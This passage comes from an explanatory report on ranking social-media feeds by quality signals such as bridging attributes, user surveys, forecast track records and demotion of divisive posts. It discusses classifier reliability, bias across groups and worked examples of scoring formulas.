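The best-known ready-made scores for ranking come from Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs Perspective. The service launched in 2017 to detect toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion. News sites used it to moderate comments. Jigsaw later added experimental scores for qualities it wanted to encourage. According to a report carried by beSpacific, language models made this possible, since even a simple toxicity detector had once needed millions of labelled examples.

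*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) lists seven of these "bridging" attributes: affinity, compassion, curiosity, nuance, personal story, reasoning and respect. It averages them into a single score, and Stray and colleagues also used an average of bridging attributes for two of the rankings in their field experiment. Averaging lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another, so a touching anecdote with no nuance can score as well as a careful argument.

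Curiosity, for instance, means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand a person or topic better. Respect means showing regard or courtesy towards views that differ from one's own. An author can score high on respect without being able to state the other side's argument, so none of the seven scores measures steelmanning.

People found these qualities hard to label. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) describe building a set of 11,973 labelled news comments with Jigsaw to test such classifiers. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. In a first trial with crowd workers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. After the team rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

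The team then hired seven raters, trained them together and held weekly meetings to discuss difficult comments. Alpha for curiosity reached 0.63, compared with 0.19 in an earlier set that crowd workers had labelled alone. For constructiveness it rose from 0.31 to 0.44. The two sets contained different comments, so the new method may not explain the whole increase. Raters who meet every week can also learn each other's habits, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

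*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) used scores for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories because those classifiers performed best. The classifiers for nuance, compassion and respect did less well, at least early on. Comments that scored high on constructiveness also tended to be the longest, and some readers found them exhausting. Ranking a feed by such a score might therefore favour length as much as thoughtfulness.

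### The end of Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers users no direct help with switching to another. Researchers who ranked posts with Perspective will keep any scores they saved, but nobody will be able to score new posts the same way or rerun it to check old results.

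Reproducing results was already difficult. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, and finds that Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers used a later version to rescore the same text from a well-known collection of prompts, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, reducing the number labelled toxic by 49%.

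The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If the limit applied to the bridging attributes too, an author who stated a position first and qualified it later might have got no credit for the qualifications.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare future tools with a fixed baseline. The datasets were built for research on toxicity and hate speech, so they are less useful for checking studies of nuance or curiosity. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with published weights and clear version numbers. A researcher can keep a copy of such a model and get the same score years later. This isn't possible with a commercial model that its owner can change or withdraw, such as Perspective or the GPT-4.1 model behind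 the humility classifier.

### What the words leave out

Even a perfect method of scoring text would miss some of what matters, such as insincerity in a comment that a model had edited to sound receptive.

A classifier also can't determine from wording whether a post is accurate. D'Alonzo and colleagues removed a label for unsupported claims because they found it too subjective and didn't want to turn the project into fact-checking. Someone might write, "I'm no expert, but I think the vaccine contains a tracking chip. Has anyone else read about this?" That post admits a limitation, states a personal belief and asks a question, so it could earn three humble labels. A doctor who replied "No vaccine has ever contained a tracking chip" would get none, and might count as a close-minded absolutist. The doctor's confidence fits the evidence, but a classifier couldn't detect that without information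 about vaccines.

Missing context causes other mistakes. Unlike the annotators, the classifier was given only the comment it was labelling. One comment quoted somebody else's insult and added only "IKR" ("I know, right"). The classifier labelled it arrogant, which the researchers count as an error because the insult wasn't the commenter's own. That is debatable, because the commenter was agreeing with the insult. When the researchers also gave models the surrounding discussion, performance got worse, so the information alone wasn't enough for models of that generation.

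Irony is hard for similar reasons. "Did you do any research at all?" is phrased as a request for information, but only non-rhetorical questions count under the codebook, so a classifier has to predict whether the question is rhetorical. Some readers in the study by Saltz and colleagues felt that comments selected for curiosity were really rhetorical questions they wouldn't bother to answer.

### Bias across groups and parties

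Some authors get worse scores for the way they speak or for mentioning who they are. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later research cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

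These findings concern toxicity, and the bridging attributes may not share all the same faults. But a score for reasoning or respect could easily favour people who write in a formal, educated style. Outsiders can't trace the causes of Perspective's faults because Jigsaw didn't document who labelled its training data or how.

*P1SCO* (2026) analysed more than 28,000 labels of social interactions on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, and found that labellers' gender, age, nationality, politics and personality all helped predict which labels they chose. People from similar backgrounds also agreed with each other more than the whole group did.

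The make-up of a small team therefore matters. Of the seven raters in the study by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to say. All seven lived around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. One admitted that it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. High agreement among these raters can't show that conservatives would have considered the same comments respectful, which is a gap in a dataset meant to help bridge political divides.

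Language models used as judges may be politically biased. The Reddit averages offer a rough check on GPT-4.1. Its averages for r/Conservative (−0.129) and r/democrats (−0.136) were almost the same, and its average for r/Republican was slightly lower (−0.172). A strong bias against one party would probably have produced a wider gap, unless a real difference between the forums hid it. GPT-4.1 also scored r/socialism and r/Anarchism higher than r/Libertarian, which could reflect either a bias or a real difference.

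A better test would swap the political side and keep the rest of the wording fixed. A researcher could write "I may be missing something, but I think the Democrats' budget will hurt small towns", switch the party, and see whether the score changes. Anthropic's paired requests work similarly, but they test a model's own answers rather than how it grades other people's writing, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

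Platforms could also use different standards for different people. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that when Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Choosing a separate cut-off for each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with only 22% for each demographic group, so people within a group evidently differ a great deal. Personal cut-offs suit a filter that hides insults, but they suit bridging less well, because someone who finds most of their opponents' posts disrespectful would see even fewer of them.

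## Later judgements: what users endorse and which claims come true

A text classifier can't determine that the doctor who flatly denied there were tracking chips in vaccines was right, or whether readers were later glad they had read the exchange. A platform gets this information only after the feed has placed the post, but can use it to rank later posts. It can predict from readers' past answers which new posts people would endorse on reflection, and it can favour authors whose earlier claims came true.

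### Surveying a few users and predicting the rest

Users like or skip many posts but will answer only an occasional survey question, so a platform that wants to rank by their answers surveys a small sample, trains a model to predict the answers, and applies the predictions to everyone. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company does this for its short videos.

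Every day, Facebook asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reweights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who replied, then converts each to a yes or no. It trains a small model to predict that result, mainly from predictions the ranking system already makes, such as the chance of a like. The model can then estimate an answer for any user and video. Meta modestly boosts videos with high estimates and demotes those with low ones.

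When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's earlier rule of thumb. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a similar system at Meta and give the exact rule. Their survey asks how likely people are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, the system adds the following amount to a video's ordinary score:

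$$\text{adjustment}=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } \hat p>0.76\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38\le \hat p\le 0.76\\ -\beta\,(0.38-\hat p) & \text{if } \hat p<0.38\end{cases}$$

The constant α sets the strength of the boost, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would be ones people wanted. For demotions it aimed for only 60% accuracy, so about 40% of demoted videos would be ones people wanted. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the prediction falls, which limits the harm from mistakes near the threshold. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03%, while taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

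Surveys like these are common. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop where staff from seven large platforms met with academics. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts.

Random sampling also makes surveys harder to manipulate. A few very active users produce much of the engagement on any platform, and some people report posts strategically to change what others see. The platform chooses who answers a survey, so a coordinated group can't flood it with responses the way it can flood Community Notes with ratings.

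The predictions are weak, though. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Such a model will often be wrong about individual posts, but it can still improve a feed. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in people's actual answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

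### What Twitter users said they wanted

The most detailed public comparison of engagement with stated preference is the audit of Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

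For each of the roughly twenty tweets, shown in random order, participants then judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the participant's political opponents and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the newest ones.

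| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
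| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked. But they liked the algorithm's political picks less than the newest political tweets from accounts they followed, and the algorithm's political picks were much angrier.

The researchers next simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and had less hostility between the parties.

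However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. The simulated feed did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how its tweets made readers feel about either side. Ranking by users' preferences may make their feeds calmer by showing them less from people who disagree with them, which is a poor result for a platform that wants to bridge groups.

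A small change to how ties were broken avoided much of this. With three possible answers and twenty tweets, many tweets tied, and the first version ordered them at random. When the researchers instead ranked tied tweets higher if they were less hostile towards the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. The change did not lower stated preference, because people had given the tied tweets the same answer.

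These reranking results are exploratory, and nobody used the reranked feed. The pool held only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey). An earlier study of Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion, with ranking by stated preference reducing people's exposure to their own group. The Twitter researchers suggest that favouring one's own party may be a more deliberate choice than favouring one's own race or religion.

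### The question and the moment

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post made someone angry and asking whether it would make people angry. The participants also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, which may be why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

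Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can also search for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

Commercial goals also influence the choice of question. Bakhshi and colleagues compared their question about returning with two others, on whether a video matched people's interests and whether it was worth their time. Adding the answer about returning to a model that predicted next-day visits raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding the answer about whether the video was worth their time left it at 78%. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to ask about returning, even though asking whether a video was worth their time is closer to asking what they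 endorse. Someone who watches compulsively could truthfully say they are very likely to return, even if they regret watching.

All of these surveys appear right after the post. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on tools for better decisions, proposes asking users a few days after they read a post whether it was worthwhile. The goal is to recommend content that users are still happy to have seen weeks later. The recommender would combine these ratings with what the person is naturally drawn to, which posts led them to others they valued, and occasional longer interviews.

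People asked about an exciting thread later may realise that it taught them nothing, but they may also have forgotten it. Forethought concedes that people may struggle to know what they want or to judge afterwards what was useful. They may also give answers that flatter themselves. For example, someone who wishes they enjoyed long articles on housing policy may ask for more of them and then scroll past them. Comparing people's answers with their behaviour can reveal this gap but can't determine which the feed should follow.

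Slow, thoughtful answers will also be scarcer than quick ones. Forethought notes that a good system needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, but people will supply that data only if the system is already good. It suggests starting with users who want the product enough to put up with clumsy questions, and using their answers to interpret signals that are easier to collect. But those users may be unusually reflective, so a model trained on their answers could make poor predictions about everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that small groups of users could deliberate at length about what a recommender should optimise, and the platform could apply their conclusions to all users. Their answers would be better considered, but they would come from even fewer people.

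Users also give explicit answers through buttons. Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook's users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But Facebook was able to train a model to predict dislikes from minor actions such as closing a post. When it used the model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

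Without a button for signalling disapproval, users have to steer the feed by refusing items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who can decide whether to open an item but not how long they then stay. Suppose they would watch a tempting video for 20 minutes and a more valuable one for 10. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will keep offering the tempting video unless they turn it down more than half the time, and only someone who cares enough about future recommendations will do that. In the model, a button that takes a little effort to press makes steering much easier, because the user can signal disapproval and still watch the video.

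Whatever the source of the answers, the trained model has to extrapolate from them. Several platforms at the workshop reported that one model could do this well for some kinds of content and badly for others, such as cats and politics. If humble or nuanced posts were rare when the platform collected its answers, the model has little basis for predicting how people will feel about them. It may rely on the low number of likes these posts usually get, and so repeat the error the survey was meant to correct. Platforms can respond by surveying more people about the kinds of post the model predicts badly.

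### Scoring a forecast

User endorsement can't show whether a post was true. For claims about the future, a platform could wait and see. Forecasters use the Brier score, which compares the probability someone gave an event with what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *q* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 60% of the time.

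| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest forecast does best. In general, if the true probability is *p*, the average score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first part reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is a penalty for stating any probability other than the true one. In this example the penalty is 0.09 for overconfidence but only 0.01 for saying 50%, so blanket hedging scores only slightly worse than stating the true probability. The gap is much larger for predictable events. If something happens 90% of the time, saying 90% scores 0.09 on average and saying 50% scores 0.25.

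*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of a good score, calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose half of a set of events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 30% chance. A forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, while one who gives each event its actual chance scores a better 0.15.

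Scoring stated confidence against outcomes is closer to the philosophers' idea of humility than counting phrases like "I might be wrong", because it rewards confidence that fits the evidence. A flat denial scores 0, the best possible score, if it is right and 1, the worst, if it is wrong.

### Track records in a feed

A forecast's score usually arrives too late to help rank the post that contained it, so the platform would have to attach the score to the author and use it to rank later posts. An earlier note in the same series, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), outlines "reliability tracking" for public figures. Software would collect a person's past statements and sort specific claims into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the person did. Readers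 would see a separate rating for each type of claim, and perhaps a warning that someone reliable on one topic overpromises on another.

Forethought considers this more or less feasible already, for between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person. Interpreting the claims is harder. Few people attach a probability to a post, and many claims are vague. "Rents will explode next year" could mean a rise of 10% or 30%. Forethought would average over the plausible readings, so if rents rose by 15% and the first reading had a weight of 70%, the author would get 70% of the credit. For disputed subjects, it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust. But then two users could see opposite ratings for the same politician, and the ratings would do little to help them agree on whom to believe.

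Most posts would add nothing to a track record, because jokes, photographs, questions and statements of value can't come true and many factual claims are too vague to check. Brier scores are noisy, so a platform would need many forecasts from each person. Showing that someone who correctly says 60% is better than someone who always says 50% would take nearly 400 independent forecasts, if the expected gap must be twice its standard error. A person who posted five times a day, with a forecast in one post out of fifty, would need more than ten years to make that many. For events with a 90% chance, nine forecasts would be enough, so a platform could identify people who hedge on near-certainties much sooner. Separate scores for each topic would leave fewer forecasts behind each score, and newcomers would have no record.

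Authors also choose what to predict. Someone who forecasts only events that are 99% certain, and assigns them 99%, will average about 0.01, while an excellent forecaster of close elections may average 0.24. A feed that compared their raw scores would promote the first forecaster, from whom readers learned nothing new. Forethought worries about rewarding boring claims like these, and about authors deleting predictions that turned out wrong. It proposes tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes posts.

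Comparing forecasters on the same questions would be a stronger remedy, because nobody gains an advantage by predicting an event that everyone saw coming. People on social media rarely forecast the same events, but a proposal by Cheng and colleagues to let readers rate the probability of factual claims from 0 to 1 could help. A platform could then credit authors only when their forecasts beat the readers' average. It would have to record the readers' ratings before the outcome was known, and the value of the comparison would depend on how well those readers forecast.

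### Ranking for accurate beliefs

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested a different way to improve accuracy, which doesn't use track records. They first had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of value and three were forecasts that events would soon settle: the S&P 500 share index, President Biden's approval rating, and whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

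About 1,000 other people then stated their beliefs, read three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. Some saw an "intelligence-based" ranking, which showed liberals the posts with the most upvotes from conservatives and the most "pass" votes from liberals, and did the reverse for conservatives. It was meant to show people good arguments that their own side overlooks. Other participants saw random posts, posts that both sides had upvoted about equally, posts popular with their own side, or the posts with the most votes of any kind.

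The researchers measured accuracy by the change in squared error, as in the Brier score. They drew many groups of 100 participants from each condition and calculated how often a group from one improved more than a group from another. For individual accuracy, the intelligence-based ranking won 80% of comparisons with random posts, 72% with posts popular on the reader's own side and 59% with the balanced ranking. But it won only 25% of comparisons with the posts that had the most votes of any kind, which participants rated the least civil.

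The balanced ranking also had mixed results. On the three matters of value, it brought beliefs closer together than the own-side feed in 65% of comparisons, but it did worse on average than the other three feeds.

Participants rated the own-side feed the most insightful, so a survey given right after reading would have favoured it, but it led to the least accurate beliefs. However, the accuracy results rest on only three events. A feed that happened to push everyone towards the answer that turned out to be right would look as good as one that improved their judgement, and drawing thousands of groups from the same participants can't distinguish the two.

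## Building the signals into a ranking

Survey predictions, text scores and ratings from opposing groups each give a post a number, and the platform then decides how that number changes the feed. The table lists the main designs, which a platform can combine.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it typically breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a weighted quality term | Engagement and quality scores, and a weight | One combined order | Classifier errors decide close contests |
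| Set a minimum quality | The same scores, and a cut-off | Posts above the cut-off, ordered by engagement | Nearly identical posts get opposite treatment |
| Rerank the top posts | The posts the platform has already picked | The same posts in a new order | Good posts that the platform dropped earlier stay missing |
| Replace or insert posts | The feed and a separate pool of posts | A feed with some new posts | Users lose posts they wanted, and the pool goes stale |
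| Demote bad posts | A score for harm | Harmful posts lower down | Careful posts gain nothing over bland ones |
| Change only political posts | A political classifier and any design above | New political posts or a new order for them | Misclassified posts get the wrong treatment |
| Let users set the weight | Users' settings or requests | A different order for each user | Users can't easily foresee the result, and may filter out other views |

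### Adding a quality term

The simplest design keeps the engagement score and adds a bonus for quality:

$$\text{score}=\text{engagement}+\lambda\times\text{quality}$$

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much predicted engagement the platform will give up for one more point of quality. Suppose Post X has an engagement score of 0.30 and a quality score of 0.20, while Post Y has 0.20 and 0.70. At λ = 0.1, Post X ranks first, with 0.32 to Post Y's 0.27. At λ = 0.4, Post Y ranks first, with 0.48 to Post X's 0.38. Post Y is 0.10 behind on engagement and 0.50 ahead on quality, so the two tie at λ = 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, and Post Y ranks first at any higher weight.

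That tie point depends on the scale of the engagement score. If the platform doubled all its engagement weights, the posts would score 0.60 and 0.40 on engagement and tie at λ = 0.4. A λ of 0.3, which used to put Post Y first, would now put it second. Platforms change these weights often, so their engineers would have to retune λ each time or convert engagement scores to a fixed scale.

Multiplying engagement by quality avoids this problem. The products are 0.06 for Post X and 0.14 for Post Y, and doubling both engagement scores leaves the order unchanged. But a post with a quality score of 0 gets a product of 0, no matter how much people want to see it.

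### When the quality score is wrong

Suppose Post Y's true quality is 0.70, but the classifier's errors on it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the other three numbers are exact, Post Y comes first this often:

| λ | Correct winner | Post Y comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Post X | under 0.1% |
| 0.15 | Post X | 13% |
| 0.18 | Post X | 36% |
| 0.20 | Tie | 50% |
| 0.22 | Post Y | 62% |
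| 0.25 | Post Y | 75% |
| 0.30 | Post Y | 87% |
| 0.40 | Post Y | 95% |

At λ = 0.22 the order is wrong 38% of the time. A platform can't avoid this by choosing a different λ, because among thousands of candidate posts, many pairs will be nearly tied at any weight.

A high λ also makes some rankings less reliable. Suppose two posts both have a true quality of 0.50, with engagement scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and the classifier makes errors of the same size on both. The first post should always rank higher, but the errors reverse the order about 1% of the time at λ = 0.2 and 32% of the time at λ = 1.

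Posts whose scores are too high by chance rise to the top of the feed. If 1,000 posts all had a true quality of 0.50, the highest score among them would be about 0.99. At λ = 0.2, that error would add about 0.10 to the post's ranking score, as much as Post X's lead in engagement. One remedy is to pull uncertain scores towards the average before adding them.

Systematic errors are worse for authors than random ones because they don't cancel out over many posts. If a classifier took 0.20 off the quality score of every post in a certain dialect, a Post Y in that dialect would score 0.50 and wouldn't overtake Post X until λ reached 0.33.

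### Combining several qualities

A platform that wants both humility and nuance needs a rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule can change the winner.

| | Humility | Nuance | Average | Product | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Post 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| Post 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Post 3 has the highest average because it leads Post 2 in humility by more than it trails in nuance. Multiplying the scores rewards balance, as it did with two groups of readers, so Post 2 wins. Post 1 wins if the platform counts only each post's higher score.

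Stray and colleagues used several rules for combining signals in a single field experiment. Their Uprank Bridging ranking averaged text scores for qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Diverse Approval took the lower of two predicted ratings, one for each party. Challenging Stereotypes took the higher of two scores. One measured how far a post defied political stereotypes, and the other was high when a reader would probably agree with the source but not the post, or the reverse. Because the rankings differ in both their combining rules and the qualities they score, either could explain a difference in their results.

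Scores can also overlap. If three classifiers all respond to angry language, adding their scores counts the anger three times. Stray and colleagues found that their scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation were strongly correlated, so they averaged the three into one score before combining it with the rest.

### Setting a minimum

With a minimum quality of 0.50, the platform removes Post X and keeps Post Y. It then ranks the remaining posts by engagement, so a post that barely passes can rank above an excellent one. Classifier errors matter most near the cut-off, where a post with a true quality of 0.55 would fail 37% of the time with the same classifier as before.

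Challenging Stereotypes used minimum standards to select a pool of posts to insert into feeds. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each candidate, and a post from X had to pass nine tests. For example, it had to score below 0.66 for outrage-bait, below 0.7 for conspiracy and below 0.4 for frivolity. Team members chose the cut-offs by judging posts with different scores.

Several lenient tests can be strict when combined. If a suitable post had a 95% chance of passing each of nine independent tests, it would have only a 63% chance of passing them all. Losing suitable posts hardly matters when a team needs a few good ones from a large pool, but it would matter more if the platform applied the same tests to posts by a user's friends.

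### Reranking, replacing and inserting

Outside researchers can't edit a platform's code, so they usually work on the posts it has already selected. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, explains how a browser extension captures the feed, changes it and displays the result. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension intercepted new posts as X delivered them, sent them to a server for scoring and returned them to the page in a new order.

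Stray and colleagues reordered lists of about 30 to 50 posts. Uprank Bridging moved the average post by 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. It ordered the posts it could move by their quality scores alone, but engagement had already determined which posts made the list. If 5% of the posts a platform picks are nuanced, a list of 50 will contain only two or three, and someone who reads the whole list will see the same posts whatever their order. A platform could go further by using the quality score when it chooses posts for the list.

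Speed also limits how posts can be ranked. The team required its rankers to respond within 500 milliseconds, and they did so more than 95% of the time. Facebook sends posts in groups of five, so the extension fetched and displayed ten, then fetched another 35 in the background. Because the first ten were already on screen, a thoughtful post in twelfth place could never reach the top.

Replacing or inserting posts solves the supply problem. The Add News ranking drew on 95 news outlets, giving half the weight to moderate sources and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It chose stories similar to posts in the user's recent feeds and limited insertions to 15% of the user's daily posts. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had rated at least 3 out of 5 for both the average Democrat and the average Republican. The team didn't systematically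 check those ratings against human ratings.

Replacing a post can remove one the user wanted to see, perhaps one by someone they know. The pool also needs constant attention. After the November 2024 election, the Diverse Approval team cut the maximum age of inserted posts from five days to one and excluded posts from before the result. In January, the program that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed for about two weeks, and users received posts more than three days old.

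### Demoting harmful posts

A platform can also score content for qualities it wants less of. The main precedent is *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), in which Jia, Lam and colleagues turned an established social-science scale into a ranking objective.

They started with survey measures of eight anti-democratic attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Because these measures were designed for people, the team rewrote them as a codebook for judging how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Each post got a rating from 1 to 3 for each attitude. The rating for partisan animosity depended on whether the post contained partisan name-calling and whether it contained emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got 1, a post with one got 2, and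 a post with both got 3. The eight ratings added up to a total between 8 and 24, and the feed put posts with the lowest totals first.

Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895. The team then gave the same rules to GPT-4 and tested it on 200 of the posts. The model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals.

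GPT-4's total scores agreed with the researchers', which hid its poor agreement on one part of the scale, support for undemocratic practices. The researchers gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating on this part, but GPT-4 matched their ratings on only 72.5% of posts. Its instructions may explain some of the mismatch, because they assigned a 2 for name-calling or exaggeration even if the post didn't support any undemocratic practice. Those features already counted towards partisan animosity, so the total could count them twice.

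To test the ranking, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to one of six mock feeds of 60 political posts or to no feed. They then measured animosity on a feeling thermometer. The table compares each group with people whose feed put the posts with the most interactions first.

| Condition | Difference in animosity (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Harmful posts demoted | −5.0 |
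| Harmful posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Harmful posts behind warnings | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Chronological order | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Demotion and replacement both did better than the engagement ranking, but neither did measurably better than chronological order. The democratic score may have added little beyond the benefit of dropping the engagement ranking. Readers also saw the feed with warnings as a greater threat to free speech than any other feed. A second experiment, with 558 people, compared demotion with the engagement ranking again, using GPT-4's scores as well as the researchers'. Demotion lowered animosity by 5.5 points with GPT-4's scores and 5.9 points with the researchers'.

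The team measured feelings immediately after one reading session, and every post in it was political. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up about 2% of posts on Facebook and about 6% on Twitter, so the same rule would change much less of an ordinary feed.

Demotion has an advantage when a platform is unsure what makes a post excellent, because it leaves most posts alone. But it gives authors no credit for nuance, so a careful explanation and an empty slogan rank equally if neither does harm. Stray and colleagues combined demotion with promotion in a ranking that took the bridging score, then subtracted half of a toxicity score and half of what they called a "persuasion" score. A post with 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for toxicity and 0 for persuasion gets 0.2, so it ranks above a recipe that scores 0 on all three.

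### Posts outside politics

Suppose a wedding photo has an engagement score of 0.30 and a nuance score of 0. At λ = 0.25, Post Y overtakes it with a total of 0.375. The photo scores 0 because nuance doesn't apply to it, while a crude political post scores 0 because its author ignored every complication. A formula that treats these cases alike will gradually fill the feed with political argument, including for people who came to see their friends.

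One solution is to give posts outside politics the average quality score of political posts, which makes the bonus neutral for them. Another is to swap political posts only with each other, which keeps the amount of politics in the feed the same. If a feed shows the photo, Post X, a recipe and Post Y in that order, a nuance rule could swap X and Y while the photo and the recipe stay where they are.

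Diverse Approval came close to this by replacing political posts in their original positions, but it also added political posts to feeds in which they made up less than 15%. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed, so even a feed entirely about gardening would lose a fifth of its posts.

These designs also depend on identifying political posts. The classifier for Diverse Approval correctly classified 89.3% of posts in a test on X, with an F1 of 0.73. A platform would have to decide what counts as political. False certainty about vaccines can do harm even if a post mentions no party or law, so a rule meant to reward humility might need to cover health too.

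### Asking a language model for the order

A platform can give a language model a list of posts and describe the order it wants, instead of scoring posts one at a time. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the videos that YouTube recommends beside the one being watched.

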